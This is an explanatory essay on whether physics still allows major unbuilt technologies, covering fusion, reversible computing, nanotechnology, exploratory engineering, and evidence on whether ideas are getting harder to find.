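Light nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only if they collide very fast, which in practice means heating the fuel to 100 million degrees or more. The fuel also has to be dense enough, and stay together long enough, for many collisions to occur. Engineers measure success by energy gain, the fusion energy released divided by the energy supplied to the fuel. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) explains how gain depends on temperature, density and time, a relationship the engineer John Lawson worked out in the 1950s. Designers can make up for low density by holding the fuel together longer, or the reverse, but neither makes up for a low temperature.

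The only machine to achieve a gain above 1 is the National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California, which fires lasers at a tiny capsule of deuterium and tritium. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) reports that NIF reached a gain of 1.5 on 5 December 2022 and about 2.4 in later shots. NIF set the record on 7 April 2025, when 2.08 megajoules of laser light produced 8.6 megajoules of fusion energy, a gain of 4.13. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026), which runs NIF, attributes the improvement over an earlier shot of the same design to a better-made capsule and better delivery of the laser energy.

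These gains don't count the electricity that the lasers draw, which is about 300 megajoules a shot. The record shot returned less than 3% of that, as heat. A laser power station would also have to fire several times a second, while NIF fires about once a day and still wears out its equipment. In February, *National Ignition Facility Update* (Brunton 2026) reported that growing damage to the optics had led to a temporary limit on laser energy. In April, NNSA, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, approved an upgrade to raise that energy, mainly for weapons research (NNSA 2026).

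Most plans for power stations instead use magnetic fields to hold the hot fuel, usually in a ring-shaped machine called a tokamak. JET, a British tokamak, released 69 megajoules in one run in 2023, more than any other fusion experiment, but its gain was only 0.37. The company Commonwealth Fusion Systems expects a much higher gain from SPARC, a tokamak with stronger superconducting magnets. *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy* (Shankland, 2026), written for the company in August, said that SPARC would start operating in the coming months and that its design allows for a gain above 10. These are the company's own claims, but its tests of 13 of the main magnets are solid evidence on the part that outside reviewers had doubted most.

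Some of the obstacles are still scientific. In 1982 physicists found that the hot gas in a tokamak suddenly holds its heat better once it receives enough power, but for four decades they could not reliably predict how much power that takes. In November, Lee (2026) reported in *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* that a Swiss group had produced a model that can.

All three kinds of evidence suggest that fusion power stations are possible: the Sun runs on fusion, the nuclear physics is well tested, and a machine has got more energy out of the fuel than it put in. It would be very surprising if an unknown law of nature prevented such power stations, although they may never be cheap enough to compete. Fusion alone is strong evidence that physics allows at least one important technology that nobody has built.

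### The energy cost of computing

Computing has a different kind of limit, a minimum amount of heat released for each bit erased. Erasing a bit means setting it to 0 whether it was 0 or 1, which reduces two possible states to one. The memory's entropy (roughly, the logarithm of the number of states it could be in) falls by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much entropy, which they do by absorbing heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer of IBM concluded that erasing one bit at temperature *T* must release at least *kT* ln 2 of heat, which is 2.9 × 10<sup>-21</sup> joules at room temperature.

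Landauer's limit, the minimum heat given off by erasing a bit, is very small, but it adds up. *Computers That Can Run Backwards*, in American Scientist, gives the example of a computer with a trillion transistors, each switching a trillion times a second. If every switch erased a bit, the computer would give off about 3 kilowatts even at Landauer's limit. Two groups confirmed the limit by experiment in 2012.

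Chips use far more energy than this minimum. According to *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), switching one logic gate takes between 10<sup>-16</sup> and 10<sup>-13</sup> joules, which is 35,000 to 35 million times Landauer's limit. Sending a bit across the chip takes even more energy. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, used about 7 × 10<sup>-13</sup> joules for each 16-bit calculation, enough in principle to erase 240 million bits.

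Conventional chips cannot close most of that gap. A transistor that switched at Landauer's limit would make constant errors because random heat would flip it, and switching reliably takes 10 to 100 times as much energy. The wires need energy too. Allowing for both, Ho and colleagues estimated that conventional chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, give or take a factor of five. Sandia National Laboratories' *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS* (2023) estimates that low-level efficiency can improve by only about another factor of 10.

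Even very slow erasure does not always reach the limit. *Thermodynamic Constraints in Dynamic Random-Access Memory Cells* (2025) counted single electrons in ordinary silicon memory cells and found that the cells missed the limit however slowly they were erased. They missed it because, by design, they do not start out in balance with their surroundings.

The review *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (Chattopadhyay, Misra and colleagues, 2025) explains that Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. An ordinary AND gate loses information because it outputs 0 for three different pairs of inputs, so an output of 0 doesn't show which pair went in. A *reversible* computer keeps enough information to run each step backwards, so in principle it could use less energy than *kT* ln 2 per step. Quanta Magazine (2025) links the new interest in such machines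 to the slowing progress of conventional chips.

In August 2025 the London company Vaire Computing partly demonstrated the idea in a test of Ice River, a chip that combines reversible logic with a power supply that raises and lowers the voltage gradually and recovers some of the energy. It drew about 30% less than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. The saving is far below the hundredfold gain that Sandia thinks possible, and gradual switching is slow, so a fast machine would need more chips. Still, the test supports the theory's most relevant claim here, that a chip can recover some of its energy, which ordinary chips don't do.

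### A speck of dust and an artificial blood cell

The gap between existing products and physical limits is even larger for small devices. Feynman (1960) calculated in *There's Plenty of Room at the Bottom* that all the world's books could fit in a speck of dust, a cube 1/200 of an inch wide. His estimate is easy to check. The cube has a volume of about 0.002 cubic millimetres, and a solid like silicon has about 5 × 10<sup>19</sup> atoms per cubic millimetre. The cube therefore contains about 10<sup>17</sup> atoms, enough to store 10<sup>15</sup> bits at 100 atoms per bit.

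The 2-terabyte memory card falls far short of that. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* supplement describes its storage element as a cube 0.6 millimetres wide, which would mean the card uses about 600,000 atoms per bit, or 6,000 times Feynman's allowance. The true gap is probably much wider, because 0.6 millimetres looks like the thickness of the stack of memory chips, not its width. Flash memory stores roughly 20 billion bits per square millimetre of chip, so the card needs nearly 900 square millimetres of chip, which would put its atoms per bit at several hundred thousand times Feynman's allowance.

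DNA proves that matter can hold information as densely as Feynman supposed, but not that a memory card that dense could work as fast as today's. The enzyme that copies a bacterium's DNA gets through about a thousand letters, or 2,000 bits, a second, while a memory card reads hundreds of thousands of times faster. A convenient product at Feynman's density is likely but not certain.

In 1998 Robert Freitas, a researcher on medical nanotechnology, designed an artificial red blood cell, a sphere one micron (a thousandth of a millimetre) across that would carry oxygen as compressed gas. A natural red cell, which binds oxygen to haemoglobin, holds as much oxygen as a tank of the same size would at 0.51 atmospheres, and delivers about a quarter of it to the tissues. Freitas calculated that a diamond or sapphire-like shell could withstand 100,000 atmospheres, but he designed the artificial cell to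 hold gas at only 1,000. By his figures, it would deliver 236 times as much oxygen per unit of volume as a natural cell, and someone with enough of them could hold their breath for about four hours.

A simple tank would not be enough. According to an essay on the website Writings by Ray Kurzweil, a cubic centimetre of such tanks, left to leak, would run out in two minutes without natural red cells to help. Freitas therefore added pumps powered by glucose from the blood, chemical sensors, a small computer and storage for carbon dioxide, which take up some of the room.

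The calculation is convincing about the pressure, where the safety margin is a factor of 100, but much less convincing about everything else. Freitas (2000) counts 18 billion precisely arranged atoms in each artificial cell. A machine that placed one atom a second would need about 570 years to build one, and the body has some 30 trillion natural red cells. According to the supplement, which uses the design to show how far biology is from the physical limits, this version might well fail, but some artificial carrier could probably do far better than haemoglobin. That claim is more modest and more believable than the claim that this particular design would work.

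### Building with atomic precision

Freitas's cell depends on a manufacturing method that does not exist. Chemists usually make molecules by mixing ingredients and letting them collide at random. The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Nanosystems* (1992) that machines could instead carry reactive molecules to exact positions and bond them there, a process called mechanosynthesis. The Nanofactory Collaboration's *What is a Nanofactory?* describes a factory made of many of these machines, which might fit on a desk, take in gases such as propane or acetylene, and turn out large diamond-like products with every atom in place.

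Drexler's case begins with living cells. A ribosome, the cell's protein-making machine, joins amino acids in the order set by genetic instructions. Some proteins work as motors, including one with a rotor and one that walks along fibres at up to 200 steps a second. So programmable machinery on the scale of molecules is possible.

Cells are far from the best possible molecular machinery. Proteins hold their shape mostly through forces at least ten times weaker than the bonds between carbon atoms in diamond. Evolution could also keep only designs that were useful at every stage, a constraint that engineers do not share. Drexler calculated what stiffer parts could do, and chose designs that were easy to analyse over ones that would perform best. His computers, for example, would work by sliding rods of diamond. Four years later, he and the computer scientist Ralph Merkle calculated that another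 design would give off 10,000 times less heat per operation, though on less cautious assumptions.

One possible route is for engineers to design proteins that build simple tools out of stronger materials, much as proteins already help to build bone, and then use those tools to make more precise ones.

Living cells support the first of these steps but not the conclusion. Cells are soft and wet and rely on molecules jostling until the right ones meet, whereas Drexler's factories would be stiff and dry. *Grey goo is unlikely* lists several problems that machines unlike living things might face. Heat spreads too quickly at small scales for a machine to melt material in one spot, as a 3D printer does, and a device that copied itself out of rare elements would soon run short of them. These objections apply to particular designs, and Drexler's supporters can answer that they would choose others.

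A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the idea in a 2006 report to Congress, *A Matter of Size*. It accepted that people could calculate what such factories might do in theory, but found that nobody could reliably predict the range of reactions, error rates, speed or efficiency they would achieve in practice. It recommended funding researchers who could link the theory to experiments.

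*Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, by the computational physicist who writes as titotal (2023), traces what became of the Nanofactory Collaboration, an effort that Freitas and Merkle led from the early 2000s. Almost everyone in it worked on theory. One design was a tiny diamond cage with two germanium atoms at its tip, meant to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface. In simulations the pair bonded readily to the surface but tended to come away again when the tool withdrew. The germanium version failed four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. Two tools could also fuse if they touched.

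In a later paper, the group reported that the germanium tool worked every time in a better simulation. titotal doubted this because leaving the carbon behind is the higher-energy outcome. A reader replied that atomic vibrations could still favour that outcome.

Nobody has settled the question by experiment. The one experimental team, led by Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, gave up on diamond after ten months. Apparently only one group had ever imaged the diamond surface atom by atom, and without an image the team could not have told whether it had placed a carbon pair. The team switched to silicon and used a probe to flip atoms mechanically between two positions. Other researchers have had more success with other methods. IBM scientists arranged xenon atoms into the company's initials in 1990, a British group built a molecular arm that picks up another molecule and sets it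 down elsewhere, and biochemists can fold DNA into cubes and flasks.

titotal concluded that Drexler's factories were at least 60 years away at the current pace of research, if they were possible at all, and that they would probably not use diamond. Some readers objected that this measured what human researchers might soon do, when the dispute was about what a superintelligence could do. titotal replied that the physical difficulties were relevant to both. Another reader thought diamond was beside the point, since the promising designs might be cells that engineers had modified to handle industrial materials. A third knew of two or three private companies still working on mechanosynthesis.

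The readers are right that diamond's failure is weak evidence against other materials. But switching materials means giving up the calculations that made the original proposal persuasive. Molecular machines better than those in cells are very likely possible. A general-purpose nanofactory, however, exists only as a long calculation, and nobody has carried out the first step. Fusion is a better leading example for the argument.

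### The record of exploratory engineering

Drexler, Freitas and Feynman were all doing exploratory engineering, which uses known physics to work out what a future device could do before anyone can build it. Its best-known success is the space rocket. In 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket gains:

Δ*v* = *v*<sub>e</sub> ln(*m*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub>)

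Here *v*<sub>e</sub> is the exhaust speed, *m*<sub>0</sub> the mass of the rocket with its fuel, and *m*<sub>1</sub> the mass without it. Escaping from the Earth takes about 11.2 kilometres a second, ignoring air resistance and the pull of gravity during the climb. Burning hydrogen and oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the fuelled rocket must weigh about 13 times as much as the empty one. This is difficult but possible, especially if the rocket drops its empty tanks on the way. Gunpowder gives an exhaust speed of about 1 kilometre a second, which raises the ratio to about 73,000. Tsiolkovsky concluded that a rocket could reach space with liquid fuel but not with gunpowder, 41 years before one did.

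In 1945, Arthur C. Clarke proposed that three satellites could relay radio and television to nearly the whole world. Each would orbit above the equator, about 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth. An orbit at that distance takes a day, so each satellite would stay over the same spot. Satellites began relaying signals from that orbit about 19 years later.

Clarke and Tsiolkovsky correctly predicted what was possible but were less reliable about how it would be done. Clarke's relay stations included living quarters for a crew, which communications satellites have never needed. Solid fuels improved so much after Tsiolkovsky that rockets using only solid fuel have put satellites into orbit since 1961.

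Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) cites these two cases to defend exploratory engineering, and recommends that researchers combine it with estimates of how long AI would take to develop each technology. Epoch AI admits that it picked the examples to suit its argument, and that the record might look worse with all the failures included. No full list of failures exists, so nobody can calculate a success rate.

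Some failed predictions are easy to find. The Indian physicist Homi Bhabha predicted in 1955 that people would learn to control fusion energy within two decades. In 1974 the physicist Gerard O'Neill wrote that a space colony for 10,000 people might be ready as early as 1988. The Nanofactory Collaboration expected to finish the first three of its four steps by 2023, including assembling complex structures in large numbers, and to have factories on the market by 2030. It never reliably placed a pair of carbon atoms. One of titotal's readers recalled that Drexler had imagined enzymes making parts for aeroplanes, whereas industry mostly uses enzymes in things like detergents, food and drugs.

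These forecasts got the dates wrong, which does not prove that the devices are impossible. But a forecaster who never gives a date can never be wrong. The successful forecasts, by Tsiolkovsky and Clarke, relied on a few equations that physicists had tested for centuries, and addressed only whether a rocket could go fast enough or a satellite could stay in place. Bhabha's forecast depended on the behaviour of a turbulent gas that nobody had yet studied at the right temperatures, and the nanofactory needed billions of parts to work together. Exploratory engineering deserves most trust when the answer depends on few things and the margin for error is wide.

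### Why known possibilities stay unbuilt

Sometimes nobody knows how to build a device, even with a detailed description of the finished object. Power from a black hole is the extreme case. Freitas's blood cell is a more ordinary one. He could specify where each atom should go but had no way to put it there.

In other cases people know what to do next but lack the tools. Moriarty could not test mechanosynthesis on diamond without a reliable way to see its surface. Such tools often come from other fields, so it is hard to predict when they will arrive.

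Cost can hold back a technology even when the tools to build it exist. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023, while the electricity to run it for five years cost about $3,000. A chip that used no energy would have saved its owner only a tenth of the purchase price, which gave manufacturers little incentive to spend heavily on reversible computing. That incentive will grow as chips get cheaper relative to power. Cost also constrains fusion, because even a working plant would have to compete with every other source of electricity.

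People may also decide not to build something. From 1958 American engineers worked on Project Orion, a design for a spacecraft that would explode small nuclear bombs behind itself, with the blasts pushing against a heavy plate mounted on shock absorbers. Their calculations suggested that it could carry far more to the planets than any chemical rocket, and in 1959 a small model flew briefly on conventional explosives. But NASA had little interest in paying for it, and in 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space. The project ended in 1965 without a nuclear test, and the treaty still forbids its signatories from flying such a spacecraft.

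## What an unbuilt possibility shows about exhaustion

Fusion power stations and reversible computers are good evidence that physics allows more than people have built, and few sceptics would deny it. Someone who says that humans have nearly run out of things to invent usually means something narrower. There are at least three versions of the exhaustion claim, and they need different evidence:

- Physicists already know every basic law that matters to technology.
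- Nothing important remains that today's tools and industry could make.
- Whatever remains would cost more than it is worth.

A reader can easily accept one of these without the others. Chess players have known all the rules for centuries and still find strong new moves.

### Whether physicists know all the laws that matter

In 1894 the physicist Albert Michelson, who later won a Nobel Prize, said at the dedication of a physics laboratory in Chicago that it seemed probable that "most of the grand underlying principles have been firmly established". He expected further progress to come mainly from applying those principles rigorously and measuring more precisely. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays the next year. By 1905 physicists had also discovered radioactivity and the electron, and had introduced the quantum and special relativity. Michelson was more cautious than people who quote him suggest,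 because he began the same sentence by warning that it is never safe to rule out further marvels. He was also right about the importance of measurement, since Max Planck introduced the quantum in 1900 to account for very precise measurements of the light from hot objects.

The journalist John Horgan revived the idea in *The End of Science* (1996), after physicists had spent most of a century testing the newer principles. He argued that people can make discoveries as large as evolution, quantum mechanics or the structure of DNA only once, and that further research might bring only "incremental, diminishing returns". Michelson's mistake does not prove Horgan wrong, since a forecast that failed in one century may still come true in the next. But Horgan explicitly left applied science out of his argument, so a reader could accept all of it and still expect startling inventions.

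Sean Carroll, a theoretical physicist, has made the best case that physicists completely know the laws underlying everyday life, in which he includes biology, chemistry and technology. He made it in blog posts from 2010 and in a 2021 paper, *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes*. Any unknown particle that could affect a chemical reaction, a living cell or a machine would have to act on electrons, protons or neutrons. According to quantum field theory, if a particle can bounce off an electron, then an electron and an antielectron that collide can create that particle along with its antiparticle, and the strength of the interaction sets the rate of both processes. Physicists have searched for new particles in colliders for decades, and any they have missed must be too heavy to make, too short-lived to matter, or too weakly coupled to ordinary atoms to have a noticeable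 effect.

Dark matter is an unknown that may be irrelevant to engineers. Robin Corbet's *A Less Terrifying Universe?* points out that even if physicists identified its particles, there would be no clear way to use them in a technology. Astronomers have detected dark matter only through its gravity, so a device made of ordinary atoms could hardly act on it.

Carroll's argument weakens the analogy with fission. When Rutherford and Soddy estimated the energy in radioactive atoms in 1903, nobody knew that atoms had nuclei, and the neutron would not be discovered for another 29 years. Fission came from a part of physics that people were still discovering. If Carroll is right, no such part remains at the energies engineers work with. Anyone who expects another energy source as unsuspected as fission was in 1890 would then have to explain where the new physics would come from.

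Some theories that unify the forces predict magnetic monopoles, particles with a single magnetic pole. These would be far too heavy for any collider to make, but some might survive from the early universe. In the early 1980s Valery Rubakov and Curtis Callan calculated that such a monopole could make protons decay on contact, which would turn most of their mass into energy. A monopole would therefore be an extraordinary power source, but nobody has found one.

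The analogy is also stronger if it starts in 1935, when physicists could have worked out from published results that splitting uranium would release energy, but had not yet done so.

### Known laws with unknown consequences

Carroll does not suggest that physicists know everything their laws imply. Paul Dirac, a founder of quantum mechanics, wrote in 1929 that physicists knew the laws behind the whole of chemistry, but that applying them exactly led to "equations much too complicated to be soluble". The difficulty comes from the number of combinations. A full description of 300 particles, each with two possible states, can require 2<sup>300</sup> numbers, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Even a speck of metal contains far more than 300 electrons. Physicists therefore use approximations, which can leave out an entire phenomenon.

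High-temperature superconductors are the best-known example. A superconductor carries electric current without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. From 1973 to early 1986, the highest such temperature on record was about 23 kelvin (−250 °C), and many physicists thought the standard theory ruled out superconductivity much above 30. Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, then found signs of superconductivity at about 30 kelvin in a ceramic made of lanthanum, barium, copper and oxygen. Within a year other researchers had replaced the lanthanum with yttrium and reached 93 kelvin. Engineers could then cool a superconductor with cheap liquid nitrogen, which boils at 77 kelvin, instead of liquid helium.

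The electrons in these cuprate ceramics obey equations that physicists wrote down in the 1920s. No theorist had used the equations to predict the superconductivity that Bednorz and Müller found, and physicists argued for decades afterward about how it works. Chemists in Caen, France, had already made a ceramic of the same four elements and published a paper on it, but they were interested in other properties and did not cool it enough to see it superconduct. Bednorz came across their paper in late 1985.

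Theorists predicted topological insulators, materials that block current in their interior but always conduct it on their surface. Charles Kane and Eugene Mele worked out the two-dimensional version in 2005, about 75 years after physicists had the necessary quantum mechanics, and a group in Würzburg confirmed the effect experimentally in 2007. By 2009 experimenters had shown that bismuth telluride, which manufacturers had used in small electric coolers since the 1950s, was a three-dimensional example. In 2019 Maia Vergniory and colleagues checked about 27,000 known crystals by computer and found that more than a quarter were topological in some way. Few products use these surface currents, though, so the case is stronger evidence that consequences of known physics can stay hidden than that the hidden ones are valuable.

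The economist Noah Smith (2026), in *A conversation with Claude*, expects AI to find more consequences of this sort. He grants that AI will not get much further where humans already know most of what there is to know. But scientists have concentrated on patterns that fit into a short formula, because people can remember it and pass it on. Other patterns may be stable and useful but too complex for a person to hold in mind. Smith gives the example of language. Engineers built programs that use it fluently, though no one had written down simple laws for how it works. This success shows that useful knowledge doesn't have to fit into a short formula, though it doesn't show how many other fields are like language.

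### Whether anything reachable remains

Everyday experience offers some support for the view that little is left to invent. The blog post *You Call this Progress?*, by someone born in 1970 who builds scientific instruments, describes computers, the internet, mobile phones and satellite navigation as "substantial refinements in pre-existing gizmos". Airliners fly no faster than they did in 1970.

In *A possible declining trend for worldwide innovation* (2005), Jonathan Huebner, a physicist at a US Navy weapons centre, tried to measure how much is left to invent. He took 7,198 events since the mid-15th century from a published history of science and technology and divided each year's count by the world's population. On the best-fitting curve, the rate peaked in 1873 at about 16 events a year per billion people, then declined through the 20th century, although people were better educated and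 had computers to help them.

Huebner expected the rate of technological development to follow a bell curve, slow at first, fastest when people had found half of what there was to find, and then slow again, so that the total number of developments is finite. After adjusting the curve for population growth, he estimated that the world had reached 85% of the total in 2004 and would reach 95% in 2038. His limit is economic. His example is a canal across the United States from the Pacific to the Atlantic, which physics allows but which would never be worth the money. Adler (2005), in *Entering a dark age of innovation*, quotes his suspicion that "we've discovered most of the major branches on the tree of technology" and are now filling in twigs and leaves.

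Adler also collected replies, including one from the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who called the list of events arbitrary. Drexler preferred to track measurable abilities such as the speed of transport or the cost of computing, some of which have grown exponentially and others not. John Smart, who ran a foundation that studied accelerating change, thought that much innovation had moved into software and automated design, where chroniclers don't see it. Huebner answered that anything chroniclers miss is probably minor. Even Horgan wrote in Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick* that Huebner "sounds as kooky as Kurzweil".

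The complaint about the list is the weaker part of the criticism. According to the Adam Smith Institute's *Are we innovating less?*, the researcher Woodley compared Huebner's series in 2012 with three indices that other people had compiled for other purposes, and found close agreement. Its correlation with the counts in Charles Murray's book *Human Accomplishment* was 0.865, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Historians may share the same blind spots, but Huebner's numbers evidently reflect more than his own judgment.

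Dividing by population is a bigger problem. Modis (2005), in *Discussion of Huebner Article*, attributes the decline to a fall in the share of the world's people who produce innovations. Huebner anticipated this and also counted patents per US resident, which peaked in 1916. But Bailey (2005), in *Creative Accounting*, reports Smart's finding that with newer data the patent rate was back to 95% of its peak. The total can also rise while the rate per person falls. By Huebner's own formula, the number of important developments worldwide kept growing for a century after the supposed peak, from about 20 a year in 1873 to about 40 around 1980.

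The 85% figure depends almost entirely on the choice of curve. Any bell curve encloses a finite area, so fitting one was bound to produce a limit. Huebner considered only one alternative, a rate that grows exponentially forever. If the rate per person fell to a low level and stayed there, the total would have no limit. Modis, who also expected a slowdown, told Adler that the world was then near the peak, with as much change ahead of it as behind.

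Huebner's curve of discoveries per person had also been falling for 65 years when Hahn and Strassmann found barium in irradiated uranium, so the rate of discovery did not predict how important the next discovery would be.

Near the end of the paper, Huebner allows that people may be approaching the limits of the human brain rather than the limits of technology. He lists AI among the inventions that might reverse the decline. His data fit both explanations, but the two have opposite implications for superintelligence. If the brain is the limit, a better mind would find plenty left to invent.

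*A Less Terrifying Universe?* also arrives at a limit, but differently, by assuming one to explain why we see no aliens. Corbet supposes that the galaxy has a modest number of civilisations and that their technology levels off, without another leap comparable to harnessing electricity. Corbet offers some support for the levelling off. Papers and patents seem to be getting less disruptive, the growth of computing power has slowed, and Americans have used less energy per person since 1979.

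The evidence on disruption comes from a measure called the CD index. A paper or patent scores close to 1 if later work cites it without citing its predecessors, as though it had replaced them, and close to −1 if later work cites both. *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?* (2026), a survey of such studies, includes one by Funk and Owen-Smith of 2.9 million US patents, which found a decline between 1977 and 2005. Corbet cites a larger 2023 study by Park, Leahey and Funk, which found a similar decline in average scores but a roughly constant number of highly disruptive papers and patents. Vincent Holst and colleagues argued in 2024 that much of the decline came from records with missing references, which get the maximum disruption score and are more common among older papers.

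Our failure to detect alien technology is weak evidence about technology in general. Astronomers have looked for Dyson spheres, for example, which are structures that would capture most of a star's light. A civilisation with one would command about 10<sup>26</sup> watts, or 5 trillion times what humans use. We can infer very little from not seeing any about whether someone could make a better memory chip or a fusion plant. Civilisations may also be rare, which Corbet acknowledges would explain the lack of detections. Corbet expects humans to achieve controlled fusion fairly soon and thinks that other civilisations may be much more advanced than ours, so the paper does not claim that nothing remains to be invented.

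### Whether what remains is worth its cost

The strongest evidence that invention is getting more expensive comes from Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*. They start from a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

For each industry they measured how fast something useful had improved, such as the yield of a crop, and how much research had gone into it. They generally counted researchers by dividing research spending by the wages of skilled workers, so that rising pay would not look like rising effort. Research productivity is then the growth rate divided by that number. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, a critical essay from 2025, sets out their main results:

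| What improved | Period | Growth | Increase in research effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of transistors on chips | 1971 to 2014 | Steady at about 35% a year | 18-fold |
| Yields of major US crops | 1969 to 2009 | Steady at about 1.5% a year | 6-fold to 24-fold |
| Productivity of the US economy | Since the 1930s | Slower than before | About 20-fold |

Research productivity in chips fell by about 7% a year. For the whole economy it fell by about 5% a year, so the United States has to double its research effort roughly every 13 years to keep growth steady. No country can do that indefinitely with human researchers.

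"Harder", however, is measured here against steady percentage growth, and Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* asks why that should be the benchmark. Transistor density doubled about every two years, so between 1971 and 2014 it rose some 3 million-fold, and the number of transistors added to each square millimetre in a year rose by about the same factor. The number of researchers rose 18-fold, so the average researcher in 2014 added more than 100,000 times as many transistors per square millimetre in a year as one in 1971. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* accepts that ideas are getting harder to find, but adds that people also get better at finding them and that growth depends on the balance between the two.

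In a 2017 article for managers, *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*, Bloom's group saw encouraging signs that new concepts "have not been depleted", though each is harder to find. Ideas can become harder to find long before they run out. One reason may be the limits of the researchers themselves. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) cites work by the economist Benjamin Jones on how much a researcher must learn before contributing anything new, a burden that grows as knowledge does. This burden limits human careers, but it would apply much less to a machine that could absorb a whole field in a day.

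Other economists doubt that ideas have become harder to find. *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) compares US firms' patents with their research spending over 45 years. By Asterisk's account of an earlier version, the average firm got about 50% more patents per research dollar than in 1977, although the data varied too much to be sure of an increase. It also got three times as many breakthrough patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones. But firms' growth has declined after allowing for their patents. The Asterisk article suggests that inventive firms may now find it harder to take customers from less productive ones.

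Fort and colleagues' evidence is a good reason not to infer the supply of ideas from economic growth alone. But firms file patents partly for legal and strategic reasons, so a patent in 2020 may represent less of an idea than one in 1980. Ideas are probably getting harder to find in many fields, though more slowly than Bloom's figures suggest.

Further research is a waste of money only if its cost exceeds its benefit, so even a steep rise in cost would not be enough to show that it is. Jones and Lawrence Summers made a rough comparison of the two in 2020. Suppose each year's research takes 2.7% of a country's income and makes the country permanently 1.8% richer. If future income is discounted at 5% a year, the permanent gain is worth 36% of one year's income (1.8 ÷ 0.05), or about 13 times what the research cost. They then allowed for delays and for the investment needed to put new ideas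 to use, and still found it difficult to get the return below $4 for each dollar. This is an average over all research, and the next dollar may return less. But an average that high is hard to reconcile with the view that no remaining research is worth its cost.

The work of Bloom and colleagues can be cited against superintelligence, but it also gives a reason to think AI could help growth. If the main obstacle to growth is that each researcher achieves less, then, as the Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* observes, the remedy is to add many more researchers, which AI might supply. The results of Fort and colleagues are less encouraging for AI, because extra ideas help less when markets are slow to use them.

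### What a known but unbuilt technology refutes

Fusion power refutes the idea that existing machines are close to the limits set by physics. That idea is cruder than the three exhaustion claims, and fusion doesn't disprove any of those outright. It relies on laws that physicists already know, nobody has shown that present industry can build a working fusion power station, and nobody knows whether one would pay for itself.

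Project Orion comes closer to showing that a reachable technology remains unbuilt. American industry could probably have built the spacecraft in the 1960s, but governments chose not to. Engineers knew roughly how to build it, so Orion does not support the premise that such technologies remain unbuilt for lack of knowledge.

That premise requires technologies that are reachable but undiscovered, and the only known examples are from the past. In 1935 somebody could have said that nothing important remained within reach of existing laboratories, and no one could have cited fission to prove them wrong. The same was true of the cuprate superconductors in 1985. People can check the claim only for past dates, and for those it has been false. This is decent evidence that it is false now, but not proof, because a finite supply of discoveries would also keep yielding new ones until it ran out. Huebner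 tried to show that the supply was almost exhausted. Since his method fails, the record of past discoveries is still the better guide.

### Surprises that nobody can list

A sceptic may answer that a list of unbuilt technologies is no help, because people have already thought of everything on it. Sanders's *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* applies this reasoning to fusion. Sanders expects that a superintelligence asked for a fusion power plant would do what human engineers do, only better. It would start from known confinement methods, run imperfect simulations and plan experiments to improve its designs.

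That may well be right about fusion, but a familiar purpose doesn't imply a familiar method. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in 1914, 31 years before the first test, so by Sanders's standard the bomb was something that humans had at least considered. Fission still astonished the world's leading nuclear physicists. People have talked about room-temperature superconductors for decades, but if someone announced the formula for one tomorrow, it would still be a great surprise.

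So a list of known possibilities can show where surprises might occur, though not what they will be. It is less useful for purposes that nobody has thought of, where a count of what people have not tried is more informative. There are about 24 million ways to choose five elements from 80, before deciding on their proportions or how to arrange the atoms. The main database of inorganic crystals has only a few hundred thousand entries, many of them with fewer than five elements. One of the best cuprates, discovered in 1993, is a five-element material made of mercury, barium, calcium, copper and oxygen that superconducts at about 134 kelvin. Most untested combinations are surely useless or unstable, but anyone who believes that none of them would be important is making a claim about millions of materials that nobody has examined.

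### Unbuilt because it is hard

People tend to build easy things first. The technologies they know about but have not built are therefore likely to be difficult, and some may remain out of reach however clever the designer. Fusion fits this pattern, since governments have funded research on it for more than 70 years. On this view, unbuilt technologies are a misleading sample because people have already tried and failed to build them.

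Bostrom's technological completion conjecture is the most direct reply. He proposed in *The Future of Humanity* (2009) and again in *Superintelligence* (2014) that, if scientific and technological work does not effectively cease, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. Difficulty would then only delay such a capability. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular devices, so nobody has to build Orion if another kind of ship can carry the same loads to the planets. It also leaves out feats such as repeating ten minutes of Niagara Falls, which would be hard to call an important capability.

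This is a conjecture, but it is plausible because there is usually more than one way to achieve something useful, and because people have a lasting reason to keep trying. But it applies only if work continues. If research costs rise as fast as Bloom and colleagues found, people might reasonably give up on some fields, which is close to what Huebner meant by an economic limit. Bostrom also sets no date, so a sceptic could accept the conjecture in full and still expect the remaining technologies to take ten thousand years. The conjecture therefore gives little support to the premise that some are within reach now.

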